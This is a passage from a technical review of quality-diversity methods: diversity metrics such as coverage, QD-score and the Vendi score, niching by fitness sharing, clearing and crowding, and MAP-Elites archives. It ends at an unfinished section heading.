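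Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on simulated data and Wikipedia sentences whose diversity they had varied in known steps. Mean pairwise distance correlated with the true order of diversity about half as strongly, on average, on the real text as on the simulated data, and they advise against using it. They didn't test agents, but the same arithmetic problem applies to them. A larger distance can also hurt performance. In Bettini and colleagues' two-a-side soccer simulation, teams of players that couldn't kick did best at a distance of 0.2 and worse at 0.1 or 0.5.

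Coverage is the share of niches with at least one member. The niches are usually the cells of a grid that divides the descriptor space. The QD-score is the sum of the fitness of the best agent in each filled cell. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 25 cells, 16 of which contain agents with fitness between 70 and 95. Coverage is 16/25, or 64%, and the QD-score is 1359.

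Filling the nine empty cells with poor agents that score 20 each raises coverage to 100% and the QD-score to 1539. Improving all sixteen original agents by 10 points instead raises the QD-score only to 1519. The QD-score also depends on where the fitness scale starts, because adding 50 points to every agent's fitness adds 50 for each filled cell. Neither measure depends on how many agents share a cell, so a niche with one agent left counts as much as a crowded one.

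### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that needs no grid. The developer chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical behavior and 0 for completely different behavior, and puts the similarities of all *n* members into an *n* × *n* matrix K. (The function must also be positive semidefinite, which keeps every eigenvalue from being negative.) If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/*n*, then

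Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. The score ranges from 1, when all members are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common. It therefore reads as the effective number of distinct members.

Take four agents in two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
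| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This matrix has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing them by 4 gives ½, ½, 0 and 0, whose entropy is log 2, so the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2.

If three agents are identical and the fourth is completely different, the eigenvalues become ¾ and ¼ and the score is 1.75. The two original pairs also score 1.75 if the similarity between the pairs is 0.5 instead of 0. So an uneven population and one whose members are moderately alike can't be told apart by the score alone.

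The Vendi score is insensitive to rare behavior. In a population of 31 identical walkers and one hopper, the score is 1.15, and losing the hopper lowers it only to 1, whereas coverage would fall by a whole niche. The score also doesn't account for fitness, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it together with a measure of quality.

### What AutoQD found

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five baselines on six simulated robots, using three random seeds. Three baselines used AutoQD's search algorithm with different descriptors: hand-written ones (mostly foot contact), AURORA's encoding of the last state in a run, and an AURORA variant's encoding of whole trajectories. The other two, DvD-ES and SMERL, train ten policies or skills to differ from each other. The table compares AutoQD with the hand-written descriptors and the basic AURORA. Its QD-scores are in units of 10,000 and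 are computed on a grid of hand-written descriptors.

| Task | QD-score: AutoQD | Hand-written | AURORA | Vendi score: AutoQD | Hand-written | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
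| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score of all six methods on every task and the highest Vendi score on four tasks. On Walker2d it found many variations in how the feet move but few that involve lifting the legs. The researchers suspect that the search settled early on stable, easily found movements, and that describing behavior with only four numbers then left little room to represent other variations.

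They also tested the BipedalWalker populations with altered friction and altered body mass, summing the performance of each population's best policy across the range of changes. AutoQD scored highest in both tests. DvD-ES, whose ten policies behaved almost identically (Vendi score 1.06), reached 84% of AutoQD's total for friction but only 38% for mass. So the value of a varied population seems to depend heavily on what changes, though this evidence comes from a single task.

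A better search algorithm can matter as much as a better descriptor. PGA-ME, which improves policies with gradients, used hand-written descriptors but had higher average fitness than AutoQD on all six tasks and higher coverage on three.

### How the numbers mislead

Some of AutoQD's lead in QD-score probably comes from the size of its archive. All the grids used during the search had ten intervals per dimension. AutoQD describes behavior with four numbers, so its archive had 10,000 cells. The hand-written baseline uses foot contact, which gives only 100 cells for a robot with two feet. On the three tasks with two-footed robots, the baseline filled 89 to 94 cells and AutoQD filled 157 to 332, so the grid used for scoring must have been finer than the baseline's own archive. The Ant comparison is fairer because the ant has four feet, which gave both archives 10,000 cells. AutoQD still filled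 2,046 cells there, compared with the baseline's 918.

Grid size complicates any comparison of this kind. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that finer grids have more cells to fill and that the number of cells grows rapidly with each added dimension. Sixteen agents that cover 64% of a 5 × 5 grid can cover at most 16% of a 10 × 10 grid. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* avoids cells by adding up the quality of nearby agents over the whole behavior space, but the developer must still choose how close an agent has to be to count as nearby.

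Weak agents can inflate coverage, as happened on HalfCheetah. AutoQD filled 238 cells there, compared with 94 for the hand-written descriptors, and had a higher Vendi score. But many of its policies slid slowly along the ground with small leg movements, and its population's average fitness was 903, compared with 2526 for the hand-written descriptors. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis multiplied each Vendi score by the population's average fitness on a common scale, the hand-written descriptors scored higher, 2.07 to 1.35.

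Noise can also make an archive look more diverse than it is. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that an algorithm that tests each agent once tends to keep the lucky ones. An agent that behaves erratically can fill several cells, since it lands somewhere different each time. They re-tested every agent in the final archives 512 times and moved it to the cell for its median behavior. MAP-Elites generally lost a larger share of its QD-score after this correction than the methods designed for noise. On one walking task, its corrected score was lower than that of a search that generated random agents and kept the best in each cell. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected archives "illusory".

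Comparing weights is an even less reliable way to measure behavioral diversity, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 128 units has 128! equivalent orderings, so a population could consist of reshuffled copies of one policy and still show large distances between weights. Comparing actions in the same situations avoids this problem if the situations are varied enough.

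### A monitoring routine

The developer should choose the test situations, the descriptor, the grid, a minimum acceptable fitness and the similarity function before training starts, and not change them during the run. Retraining an encoder partway through makes earlier and later descriptors incomparable. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set their similarity function so that two policies at the median distance have similarity 0.5. That works for comparing finished populations on one scale, but a developer who recalculated the median at every step could miss a collapse in diversity. If all the distances shrank tenfold, the median would shrink with them and the Vendi score wouldn't change.

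At each selection step, the program should log:

- which agent copied which, whether it copied weights or only hyperparameters, and each agent's founder
- every agent's fitness and the number of test runs behind it
- the raw transcripts or trajectories from the fixed test situations, so that the developer can apply a different descriptor later
- the count and effective number of lineages, the Vendi score, and coverage both with and without the fitness minimum

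A developer needs two comparisons to interpret these figures. The first is with independent runs that use the same compute, number of agents and starting points, but no copying. Without it, the developer can't tell how much variety selection has removed. The compute should include test runs, and both populations should have the same number of members when the developer measures them, because larger populations fill more cells. The second comparison is with policies that choose landmarks at random. In the *PopGen* game, four such policies would cover an average of only 2.7 of the four landmarks.

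The other comparison measures the noise. The developer tests one agent as many times as the population has members and treats the results as if they came from different agents. If these "clones" have a Vendi score of 1.6, a population score of 1.6 is no evidence that its members behave differently.

Small differences in diversity scores may also be sampling error. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) calculated a variant of the Vendi score for the designs of 73 websites and got 12.0, with a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. It used the jackknife, which recalculates the score with one item left out at a time. The ordinary bootstrap draws items with replacement, and the resulting duplicates bias the score downward.

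| Reading | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective lineages near 1, but Vendi score and coverage match the independent runs | Lineage collapse without behavioral collapse |
| Several lineages, but a Vendi score close to the clones' | Behavioral collapse without lineage collapse |
| Lineages and Vendi score both fall while the independent runs stay varied | Selection is removing behaviors |
| The independent runs lose variety too | The reward or training method favors one behavior, so gentler selection won't help much |
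| Coverage holds steady while the Vendi score falls | One behavior is taking over and others may be down to their last members |
| Coverage rises, but not above the fitness minimum | Weak agents are filling cells |
| Coverage drops when agents are re-tested | Noise was counted as behavior |

The speed of a lineage collapse also matters, because chance eliminates lineages much more slowly than a strong advantage does. For behavior, the most useful warning is a niche with only one or two members left, because the developer can still save their checkpoints before the next selection step.

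## Fitness sharing, clearing and crowding

When monitoring shows that a niche has only one or two members left, a developer can save them by hand. Niching methods build this protection into selection, so that members compete mainly with others like themselves. The three classical ones come from research on genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary search that uses both mutation and crossover:

- Fitness sharing lowers the fitness of members that have many similar neighbors. The computer scientist John Holland introduced the idea, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson improved it in 1987.
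- Clearing lets only the best few members of each niche keep their fitness. Petrowski, in *A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms*, introduced it in 1996.
- Crowding makes each new member compete for its place with an existing member that resembles it. Kenneth De Jong's version from 1975 often replaced the wrong member. Mahfoud (1995), in *Niching methods for genetic algorithms*, improved on it with deterministic crowding.

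### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing divides each member's fitness by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are. The program computes the distance *d* between every two members, and then

shared fitness of *x* = f(*x*) / Σ sh(*d*(*x*, *y*))

The sum runs over all members *y*, including *x* itself, and

sh(*d*) = 1 − (*d*/σ)^α if *d* < σ, and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the niche radius. A member identical to *x* adds 1 to the sum, and a member at distance σ or more adds nothing. The exponent α is usually 1, so a member's contribution falls linearly with distance until it reaches zero at σ. Selection then uses shared fitness in place of the original score.

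Suppose 30 members occupy two peaks with heights 10 and 5 that are more than σ apart, and members on the same peak are identical. With *n*₁ members on the higher peak and *n*₂ on the lower, the shared fitness values are 10/*n*₁ and 5/*n*₂. These are equal when 20 members are on the higher peak and 10 on the lower. If one member moves from the lower peak to the higher, shared fitness falls to 10/21 ≈ 0.48 on the higher peak and rises to 5/9 ≈ 0.56 on the lower. Selection then favors the lower peak, which moves the population back toward the 20–10 split.

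If the heights are instead 100 and 1, the same calculation gives the lower peak 30 × 1/101, or about 0.3 members, so in practice it loses all its members. If the lower peak has one occupant and the program fills the next generation with 30 independent draws in proportion to shared fitness, the probability that no draw selects that occupant is (100/101)³⁰, or 74%. For the peaks of 10 and 5, the chance of losing the lower peak in one generation is (2/3)³⁰, about five in a million.

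A niche therefore needs several expected members to survive reliably. With 101 members in the population, the peak of height 1 would have one expected member and would still disappear in 37% of generations. With 1,010 members, it would have ten, and the risk per generation would fall to about 4 in 100,000. Making selection less random also helps. Stochastic universal selection spaces its picks evenly, so a member due exactly one copy gets exactly one. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) reports that this method maintained the peaks better than two other selection rules, which lost some peaks in short runs with 30 members.

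The developer can also rescale fitness before sharing it. Taking square roots turns peak heights of 100 and 1 into 10 and 1, which gives the lower peak an expected 2.7 members out of 30. But this flattens the slopes, so selection pushes members less strongly toward the top of their peak.

Finding the best peaks may require scaling in the opposite direction. One of Sareni and Krähenbühl's test problems has 32 best solutions that score 5 and several million local optima that score between 3.2 and 4.64. With 100 members, sharing alone found none of the 32. Raising fitness to the 15th power made them easier to find, because it turns their 8% lead over the nearest local optima into a threefold one. Results were better still when the power started low and rose during the run. A power of 15 would not suit a developer who wants to keep weak niches, however, because with the peaks of 10 and 5 it would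 leave the lower one with less than a thousandth of a member.

### What sharing does on TwoMax

Most proofs about these methods apply to TwoMax, the toy problem with peaks at all zeros and all ones. They use the simple algorithm described earlier, which makes one mutated child at a time.

Without protection, this algorithm almost certainly loses one peak, provided the population size grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*. Suppose a member reaches all zeros first. Each time the algorithm picks it, mutation has about a 37% chance of flipping no bits and producing an exact copy. Creating the string of all ones requires flipping at least one particular bit, which has a probability of at most 1/*n*. Copies of the all-zeros string therefore usually fill the population before any member reaches all ones.

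As explained earlier, banning duplicate strings doesn't help, at least for populations that grow more slowly than √*n*. Sudholt also describes a stricter ban, under which no two members may have the same fitness, and it fails for any population size polynomial in *n*. Once one member reaches a peak, its descendants spread back down that side, and each one replaces any member with the same fitness on the other side. Going down is easy because almost any flip near the peak lowers fitness. Members still climbing the other side need much rarer mutations, so the descendants displace them. Both bans enforce differences that have little to do with which peak a member is on.

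*On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation* (Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges, 2019) proves that fitness sharing can fail with two members but always works with three or more, when σ = *n*/2 and distance is the difference in the number of ones. The algorithm removes the member with the lowest shared fitness after each new child.

If both members of a population of two start on the same side, which happens about half the time, they stay there. Even if they start on opposite sides, they may not find both peaks. For example, with 100-bit strings, member A might have 48 ones (fitness 52) and member B 60 ones (fitness 60). If B produces an exact copy of itself, the shared fitness of A is 52/2.52 = 20.6 and that of each B is 60/2.76 = 21.7, so A is removed. If A had 42 ones (fitness 58), its shared fitness would be 25.4, compared with 22.7 for each B, and it would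 survive. In 1,000 runs with strings of this length, only 23% found both peaks, whereas two independent searches would find both half the time.

With three or more members, the population can climb one peak and still find the other. Once two members reach the same top, they reduce each other's shared fitness and that of any others nearby. From then on, the member farthest from that top always survives, even if it displaces one with a higher raw score, so its descendants can cross the valley and climb the other side. The expected time grows in proportion to μ*n* log *n*, where μ is the population size.

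The margin that drives this descent can be tiny. Suppose two of three members are all zeros and the third has 20 ones. A child with 21 ones scores 25.159, against 25.157 for the third member. The proof assumes exact scores, but noise would hide a difference that small if the scores came from test games or sampled answers.

Making too many children at once is also dangerous. Suppose a population of two all-zero strings produces four exact copies and two children with a single 1 each. The six perfect strings crowd each other so much that the two imperfect strings rank above them, and the next generation contains no perfect string. In Oliveto and colleagues' experiments with 12 members and 100-bit strings, every run succeeded with up to five children at a time, 74% succeeded with ten, and none succeeded with twelve. Replacing a quarter of the population per round, as PBT often does, would have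 been safe on this problem.

The program could avoid the overcrowding by choosing the whole set of survivors with the highest total shared fitness. This version works even with two members, but for 32 members and eight children it would have to compare about 77 million possible sets.

### Clearing

Clearing treats a niche as having room for a fixed number of winners, its capacity κ. At each selection step, the program does the following:

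1. It sorts the members by fitness.
2. It makes the best member a winner, which keeps its full fitness.
3. It goes down the list of members closer than σ to that winner. They also keep their fitness until the niche has κ winners, and the rest get a fitness of zero.
4. It moves to the next member that still has its fitness and repeats the process.

With κ = 1, the peak of height 1 can survive beside the peak of height 100. The best member on each peak keeps its fitness and the other 28 drop to zero, so a program that always removes the lowest scorer removes one of them. If selection is random in proportion to fitness, the weaker winner can still be lost, so Petrowski recommended carrying winners over automatically.

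Clearing can also find peaks that the population has never visited. Cleared members all have the same fitness, so selection among them is random. Near an optimum of TwoMax, most mutations lead away from it, so these members tend to drift toward the valley. When one gets *n*/2 bits away from the winner, it starts a new niche, and its descendants can climb the other peak.

But the winner keeps producing similar children, which displace the wanderers. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, proved that with σ = *n*/2, a population of at least κ*n*²/4 overcomes this problem, which means 2,500 members for 100-bit strings and κ = 1. They suspect a number proportional to *n* would be enough. They also proved that much smaller populations can get stuck almost indefinitely, but this bound only matters for very long strings, since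 even at a million bits it only covers populations of up to 31.

The argument for escaping a peak depends only on how far the region around it extends, not on its height. The result therefore also holds for peaks with different heights and slopes, as long as a member can escape by moving at most *n*/2 bits. Fitness sharing has no such guarantee because it depends on the actual scores.

### Crowding

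Deterministic crowding needs no radius. Two parents produce two children by crossover and mutation, and the program matches each child with the parent it resembles more. A child replaces that parent if it scores higher.

Without crossover, each child competes with its only parent, and in the TwoMax proofs the child wins ties. The population then consists of μ separate lineages. By symmetry, each lineage is equally likely to end at either peak. The chance that all of them end at the same peak is 2 × 2^(−μ), so the population finds both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ). For eight members, this lower bound is 99.2%.

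These odds come from having many random starts, and nothing in the method corrects an unlucky draw. If a peak attracted only 5% of starting points, eight members would miss it 66% of the time, and bringing that risk below 1% would take 90 members. Language models that all start from one base model don't have random starts, so the 99.2% doesn't apply to them.

In this form, deterministic crowding amounts to independent runs that each reject changes that lower their score. Lineage collapse can't happen, because no member ever replaces another. For the same reason, a lucky discovery by one member never helps the rest, so the method loses much of what makes PBT useful.

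Probabilistic crowding makes the contest between parent and child random. A child with fitness f(*y*) beats a parent with fitness f(*x*) with probability f(*y*)/(f(*x*) + f(*y*)). This rule fails completely on TwoMax, even though its gentler selection should protect weaker niches. With 100-bit strings, a child with 71 ones beats a parent with 70 only 50.4% of the time. Mutating a string with 70 ones turns an average of 0.7 ones into zeros and only 0.3 zeros into ones. Selection is far too weak to offset this loss, so the members drift back toward 50 ones.

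Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, proved that for long strings no population size fixes this. Even in exponential time, the method almost never finds anything much better than random strings. None of their runs with 100-bit strings reached a peak.

Probabilistic crowding can succeed if fitness is scaled strongly enough. One way to scale it is to replace the fitness f with α^f. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) collects results showing that a constant base α, such as 2 or 10, is still too small for long strings. The proof of success needs a base somewhat above e*n*, where *n* is the string length, which is about 272 for 100 bits. A child that is one point better than its parent then wins at least 99.6%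 of the time, so the method is nearly deterministic crowding.

In restricted tournament selection, which Georges Harik introduced in 1995, the program draws *w* members of the population at random and finds the one most similar to the child. The child replaces that member if it scores at least as well. Because the replaced member need not be the child's parent, a successful lineage can spread within its niche, unlike in deterministic crowding without crossover.

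The method can fail if all *w* draws come from the wrong niche. If half the population is on each peak, this happens 25% of the time with *w* = 2, but only 0.4% of the time with *w* = 8. On TwoMax, the method almost surely loses a peak if the population grows more slowly than *n*^(1/*w*). It does about as well as deterministic crowding if *w* is at least 2.5μ ln *n*, because the draws then nearly always include the child's own parent. For ten members and 100 bits, that is 116 draws with replacement, but the experiments suggest far fewer are enough, since the method found both peaks with eight draws when the population had at least 32 members.

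Drawing without replacement avoids repeats, so the guarantee then requires only *w* = μ, which means comparing the child with the whole population. However, this variant can be slow when *w* is small, because the group near one peak often shrinks to a single member, and the search then makes progress on that peak only when it picks that member as a parent.

### Distance and radius

Sharing and clearing both require the developer to choose the niche radius σ, and a bad choice can leave diversity unprotected. If σ is too small, every member is alone in its niche, so sharing changes nothing and clearing removes only exact duplicates.

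If the radius is too large, different niches merge. In the earlier example with peaks of 10 and 5, if σ is twice the distance between the peaks, each member on one peak adds 0.5 to the crowding of each member on the other. With 29 members on the higher peak and one on the lower, the shared fitness values are 10/29.5 = 0.34 and 5/15.5 = 0.32. The lower peak ends up with no members, although a smaller radius would have given it ten. Clearing with κ = 1 would empty it even faster, because the best member on the higher peak would reduce the fitness of every member on the lower one to zero. Using a single radius also means assuming that the niches are about equally far apart.

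The distance measure matters as much as the radius. Oliveto and colleagues repeated their fitness-sharing experiments with Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. The table shows how often 100-bit runs that produced one child at a time found both peaks.

| Members | Difference in number of ones, σ = 50 | Hamming distance, σ = 50 | Hamming distance, σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
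| 2 | 23% | 56% | 48% |
| 3 | 100% | 76% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 12 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Two random 100-bit strings differ in about 50 positions, whichever peaks they are closer to, so with a Hamming radius of 50 the starting members hardly share fitness. Doubling the radius restores most of the effect. Clearing is just as sensitive to how distance is measured. With distance measured by the number of ones, σ = 1 and κ = 1, a population of *n* + 1 can hold one member for each possible count, and it finds both peaks. With Hamming distance, the same radius gives every distinct string its own niche, so clearing only bans duplicates, which fails on TwoMax.

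For neural networks, the counterpart of Hamming distance is the distance between weights, which is a poor basis for niches because it doesn't reliably reflect differences in behavior. Fitness sharing based on it could reward the population for keeping several copies of one policy that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

Copying adds a further problem because a clone starts with the same weights as its donor and usually moves away as it trains, even if it keeps acting the same way. The distance between two agents' weights therefore partly reflects how long ago they split. Niches based on this distance may preserve separate lineages while every agent converges on the same behavior.

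A behavior descriptor measured in fixed test situations is a better basis for measuring distance. The radius should be larger than the typical distance between repeated tests of one agent and smaller than the distance between behaviors the developer wants to keep apart. If no radius meets both conditions, the developer needs more test runs or a different descriptor.

### Choosing a method

Sareni and Krähenbühl compared the methods and recommended clearing, provided that the radius and capacity are right. On the problem with 32 best solutions, a population of 100 using clearing held 14 to 15 of them on average, more than with any other method. On an easier function with five peaks, deterministic crowding found all five early on, but members of one niche gradually moved to the next peak, and by generation 200 that niche was empty. Restricted tournament selection did better than deterministic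 crowding in every case, although its results depended heavily on *w*.

This evidence is narrow because it comes from three artificial functions whose peaks the researchers knew in advance, and they tuned *w* by experiment. People training agents rarely know how many useful behaviors exist or how far apart they are.

Clearing still makes sense for a developer who has a reliable descriptor and wants to keep niches with very different scores. The population should have room for κ winners in every niche the developer wants to keep, plus some members to explore. Fitness sharing suits niches with similar scores, especially if better niches should get more members. If there is no sensible radius, restricted tournament selection is safer, with *w* close to the population size if distances are quick to compute. Deterministic crowding is the simplest option when the starting population is already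 varied and the members don't need to learn from each other. Unscaled probabilistic crowding has few advantages.

Comparing every pair of members takes little compute relative to training a neural network, but collecting the behavior to compare can take a lot, because every agent has to run in the same test situations.

PBT could adopt crowding by changing which agent a clone overwrites. Ordinary truncation overwrites the lowest scorers, which may include the last robot that hops. A crowding rule would instead overwrite the other agent whose behavior is most like the donor's, and only if that agent scores lower, so walking robots would mostly replace other walking robots. Xu and colleagues' gap rule for language models uses only scores, so it would replace a learner with unique behavior if it fell far enough behind.

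A developer can't use the TwoMax proofs to work out how many networks such a rule would need, because the proofs assume exact scores and members that don't learn between rounds. Each protected niche also needs at least one live member, and training a slow hopper takes as much compute as training a fast walker.

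## Archives of different solutions: MAP-Elites and its successors

An archive removes the need to keep training a member in every niche. Stored members take up only disk space, and the search can return to them at any time. MAP-Elites, the best-known archive method, grew out of an algorithm that ignored fitness.

### Novelty search and stepping stones

Novelty search selects members for being unusual. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a member *x* as its average distance in behavior space to its *k* nearest neighbors μ₁, …, μₖ:

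ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of past members that were novel when the search found them. Selection uses ρ instead of fitness, and the goal serves only as a stopping condition. The archive lowers the novelty of members that repeat a behavior no longer in the population, so the search is less likely to cycle through the same behaviors.

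The stepping-stone argument for ignoring fitness is that the path to a good solution may lead through solutions that score badly, and a search that keeps only the best scorers throws these away. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. Escaping requires pushing the fingers further in, which looks like a step backward. It is usually impossible to tell in advance which poor solutions will lead to good ones, so there is reason to keep many different ones.

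They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the goal. Fitness was how close to the goal the robot finished, and the behavior descriptor was its final position. On the harder of two mazes, selection by fitness succeeded about as often as random selection (3 and 4 of 40 runs), while novelty search succeeded in 39.

This success depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by fitness solved it in 2. Novelty is a useful target when behaving differently requires some skill, but with those walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space, without learning to navigate the maze.

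### Competing only with neighbors

In other tasks, selecting for novelty alone produces members that are different but useless. Lehman and Stanley observed this when they evolved simulated creatures, using height, mass and number of active joints as the descriptor and distance traveled as fitness. Novelty search found many body shapes, but none moved well. Selecting for both novelty and fitness gave the fastest creatures, but a typical run converged on one body plan because inherently slow shapes couldn't compete.

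*Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared each creature only with its 15 nearest neighbors in descriptor space. A creature's local score is the number of these neighbors it outperforms. For example, a tall, light creature that travels 3 meters scores 15 if its neighbors all travel 2, while a compact one that travels 50 meters scores 0 if its neighbors all travel 60.

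Selecting for novelty and this local score used the available niches better than any of the alternatives. A typical run kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures in the same population. But the best creatures were slower than those from global competition, because the search spread its effort over more niches.

Local competition still leaves niches loosely defined. A creature's neighbors change as the population moves, and creatures with high local scores compete with each other across the whole population. The population can crowd into one region, leave it for another and then return. MAP-Elites replaces these shifting neighborhoods with fixed cells.

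### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the algorithm in a few lines:

1. The developer chooses a fitness measure and a few descriptors, and divides each descriptor's range into bins. Every combination of bins is a cell.
2. The program generates some random solutions, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its behavior. If several belong in one cell, it keeps only the best.
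3. It picks a filled cell at random, with equal probability for each, and makes an altered copy of the occupant.
4. It tests the copy and finds the cell where it belongs, which may not be its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, the program stores the copy there. Otherwise, it discards the copy.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

The archive is the population, so nothing else needs to stay diverse.

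For example, a descriptor for two-legged robots might record whether each foot is mostly on the ground ("down") or in the air ("up"), which gives four cells. The table shows eight new robots in turn, starting with two random ones, A and B.

| Newcomer | Left foot | Right foot | Distance | Occupant of that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | Down | Down | 6 m | None | Stored |
| B, random | Up | Up | 2 m | None | Stored |
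| A1, from A | Down | Down | 8 m | A, 6 m | Replaces A |
| A2, from A1 | Down | Up | 5 m | None | Stored |
| A3, from A1 | Down | Down | 7 m | A1, 8 m | Discarded |
| B1, from B | Up | Down | 3 m | None | Stored |
| A4, from A2 | Up | Up | 4 m | B, 2 m | Replaces B |
| A5, from A2 | Up | Down | 4 m | B1, 3 m | Replaces B1 |

A3 travels farther than every stored robot except A1, but the program discards it because A1 already occupies its cell. B travels only 2 meters, so truncation would have removed it first, but here it survives for several rounds. As long as the grid is fixed and the measurements are exact, a filled cell never becomes empty, so coverage can't fall.

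Archives without cells protect diversity less well. In *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, Cully and Demiris (2017) describe an earlier method that replaced a stored solution whenever it found a better one nearby. Good solutions from the middle of the behavior space gradually displaced the unusual ones at the edges, a process they call erosion.

### One lineage in every cell

The guarantee covers behavior but not ancestry. At the end of the example, all four cells are full, so coverage is 100%, but every occupant descends from A, so the effective number of lineages is 1. B's way of moving survives in one of A's descendants.

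Takeover reinforces itself, because a lineage that holds 90% of the filled cells supplies 90% of the parents. Chance matters less here than in PBT, because a newcomer must outscore a cell's occupant to replace it. If scores are exact, a lineage can lose a cell only to a better solution.

Conditions in real archives favor a takeover. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that the best solutions for different cells tend to cluster in one part of genotype space, because good solutions have a lot in common even when they behave differently. If so, an altered copy of one cell's solution is often a strong candidate for another cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four randomly chosen solutions and found that their lineages had passed through many regions of the grid. Counting the surviving lineages would give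 more direct evidence of a takeover.

Lineage collapse may do little harm in an archive. Cully and Demiris report an experiment in which researchers periodically erased all but ten solutions in the archive. At most ten lineages could survive each purge, but in some setups the search ended up filling 20% more cells, with solutions that were 50% better on average. The risk is that related solutions share a trait the descriptor doesn't measure. For example, four robots with a common ancestor might all rely on the same sensor, and a grid based on foot contact wouldn't reveal it.

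Solutions in one region often had ancestors in quite different ones, which also supports the stepping-stone argument. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other searches on a task in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. On average, MAP-Elites found the best single network, beating even a conventional evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary, and the task was already known to mislead searches that follow fitness. Cully and Demiris add that the eroding archive method, despite its faults, built a collection of robot behaviors at least five times faster than optimizing each behavior separately.

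### What the successors change

A regular grid with *b* bins on each of *d* descriptors has *b*^*d* cells, so ten bins give 10,000 cells with four descriptors and 10 billion with ten. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, avoid this growth by spreading a chosen number of center points evenly over the descriptor space and assigning each solution to the cell of its nearest center. The developer can then keep 10,000 cells with any number of descriptors, but the cells become coarser as descriptors are added. With ten descriptors, 10,000 cells amount to about 2.5 bins per descriptor, so quite different behaviors may compete for the same cell.

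Large archives also leave little search effort for each solution. When parents are picked uniformly from 10,000 solutions, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen per pick. Cully and Demiris had better results with a "curiosity score", which favors parents whose recent offspring were added to the archive.

CMA-ME changes how the search generates new solutions by drawing them from a normal distribution, then shifting and reshaping that distribution toward the ones that improved the archive. But once a cell holds a good solution, slightly worse ones no longer count as improvements, so the search may leave a promising region too early.

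CMA-MAE corrects this by giving each cell an acceptance threshold *t* that rises gradually. When a newcomer with fitness *f* beats the threshold, the program updates it:

*t* ← (1 − α)*t* + α*f*

Suppose the threshold *t* starts at 0 and α is 0.1. A new solution that scores 50 raises the threshold only to 5, so a later one that scores 40 still counts as progress and the search continues in that region. If α were 1, the threshold would rise to 50 and the later solution would not count as progress. A separate archive keeps the best solution for each cell. AutoQD, the method described earlier that derives descriptors from occupancy measures, uses this search.

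Random changes rarely improve a neural network with many weights. PGA-ME therefore uses the experience of the policies it has tested to train a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. It creates some new policies by mutation and others by adjusting a stored policy in the direction the critic predicts will earn more reward. This is why PGA-ME reached higher average fitness than AutoQD in the comparison described earlier.

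Updates guided by the critic can work against diversity. If walking earns more reward than hopping, an update meant to improve a hopper may turn it into a walker, which then competes for a walker's cell and leaves the archive's hopper no better than before. DCRL-ME gives the critic a target behavior as an additional input, so the updates can make a hopper better at hopping. It also trains one policy that can imitate any requested behavior, and enters specialized versions of that policy as candidates for the archive.

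PPGA uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to estimate how changes to a policy's weights would affect its fitness and each of its descriptors. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for useful combinations of these estimated gradients. PPGA can therefore steer a policy toward a neighboring cell, whereas MAP-Elites relies on random mutation to reach it.

### What an archive costs

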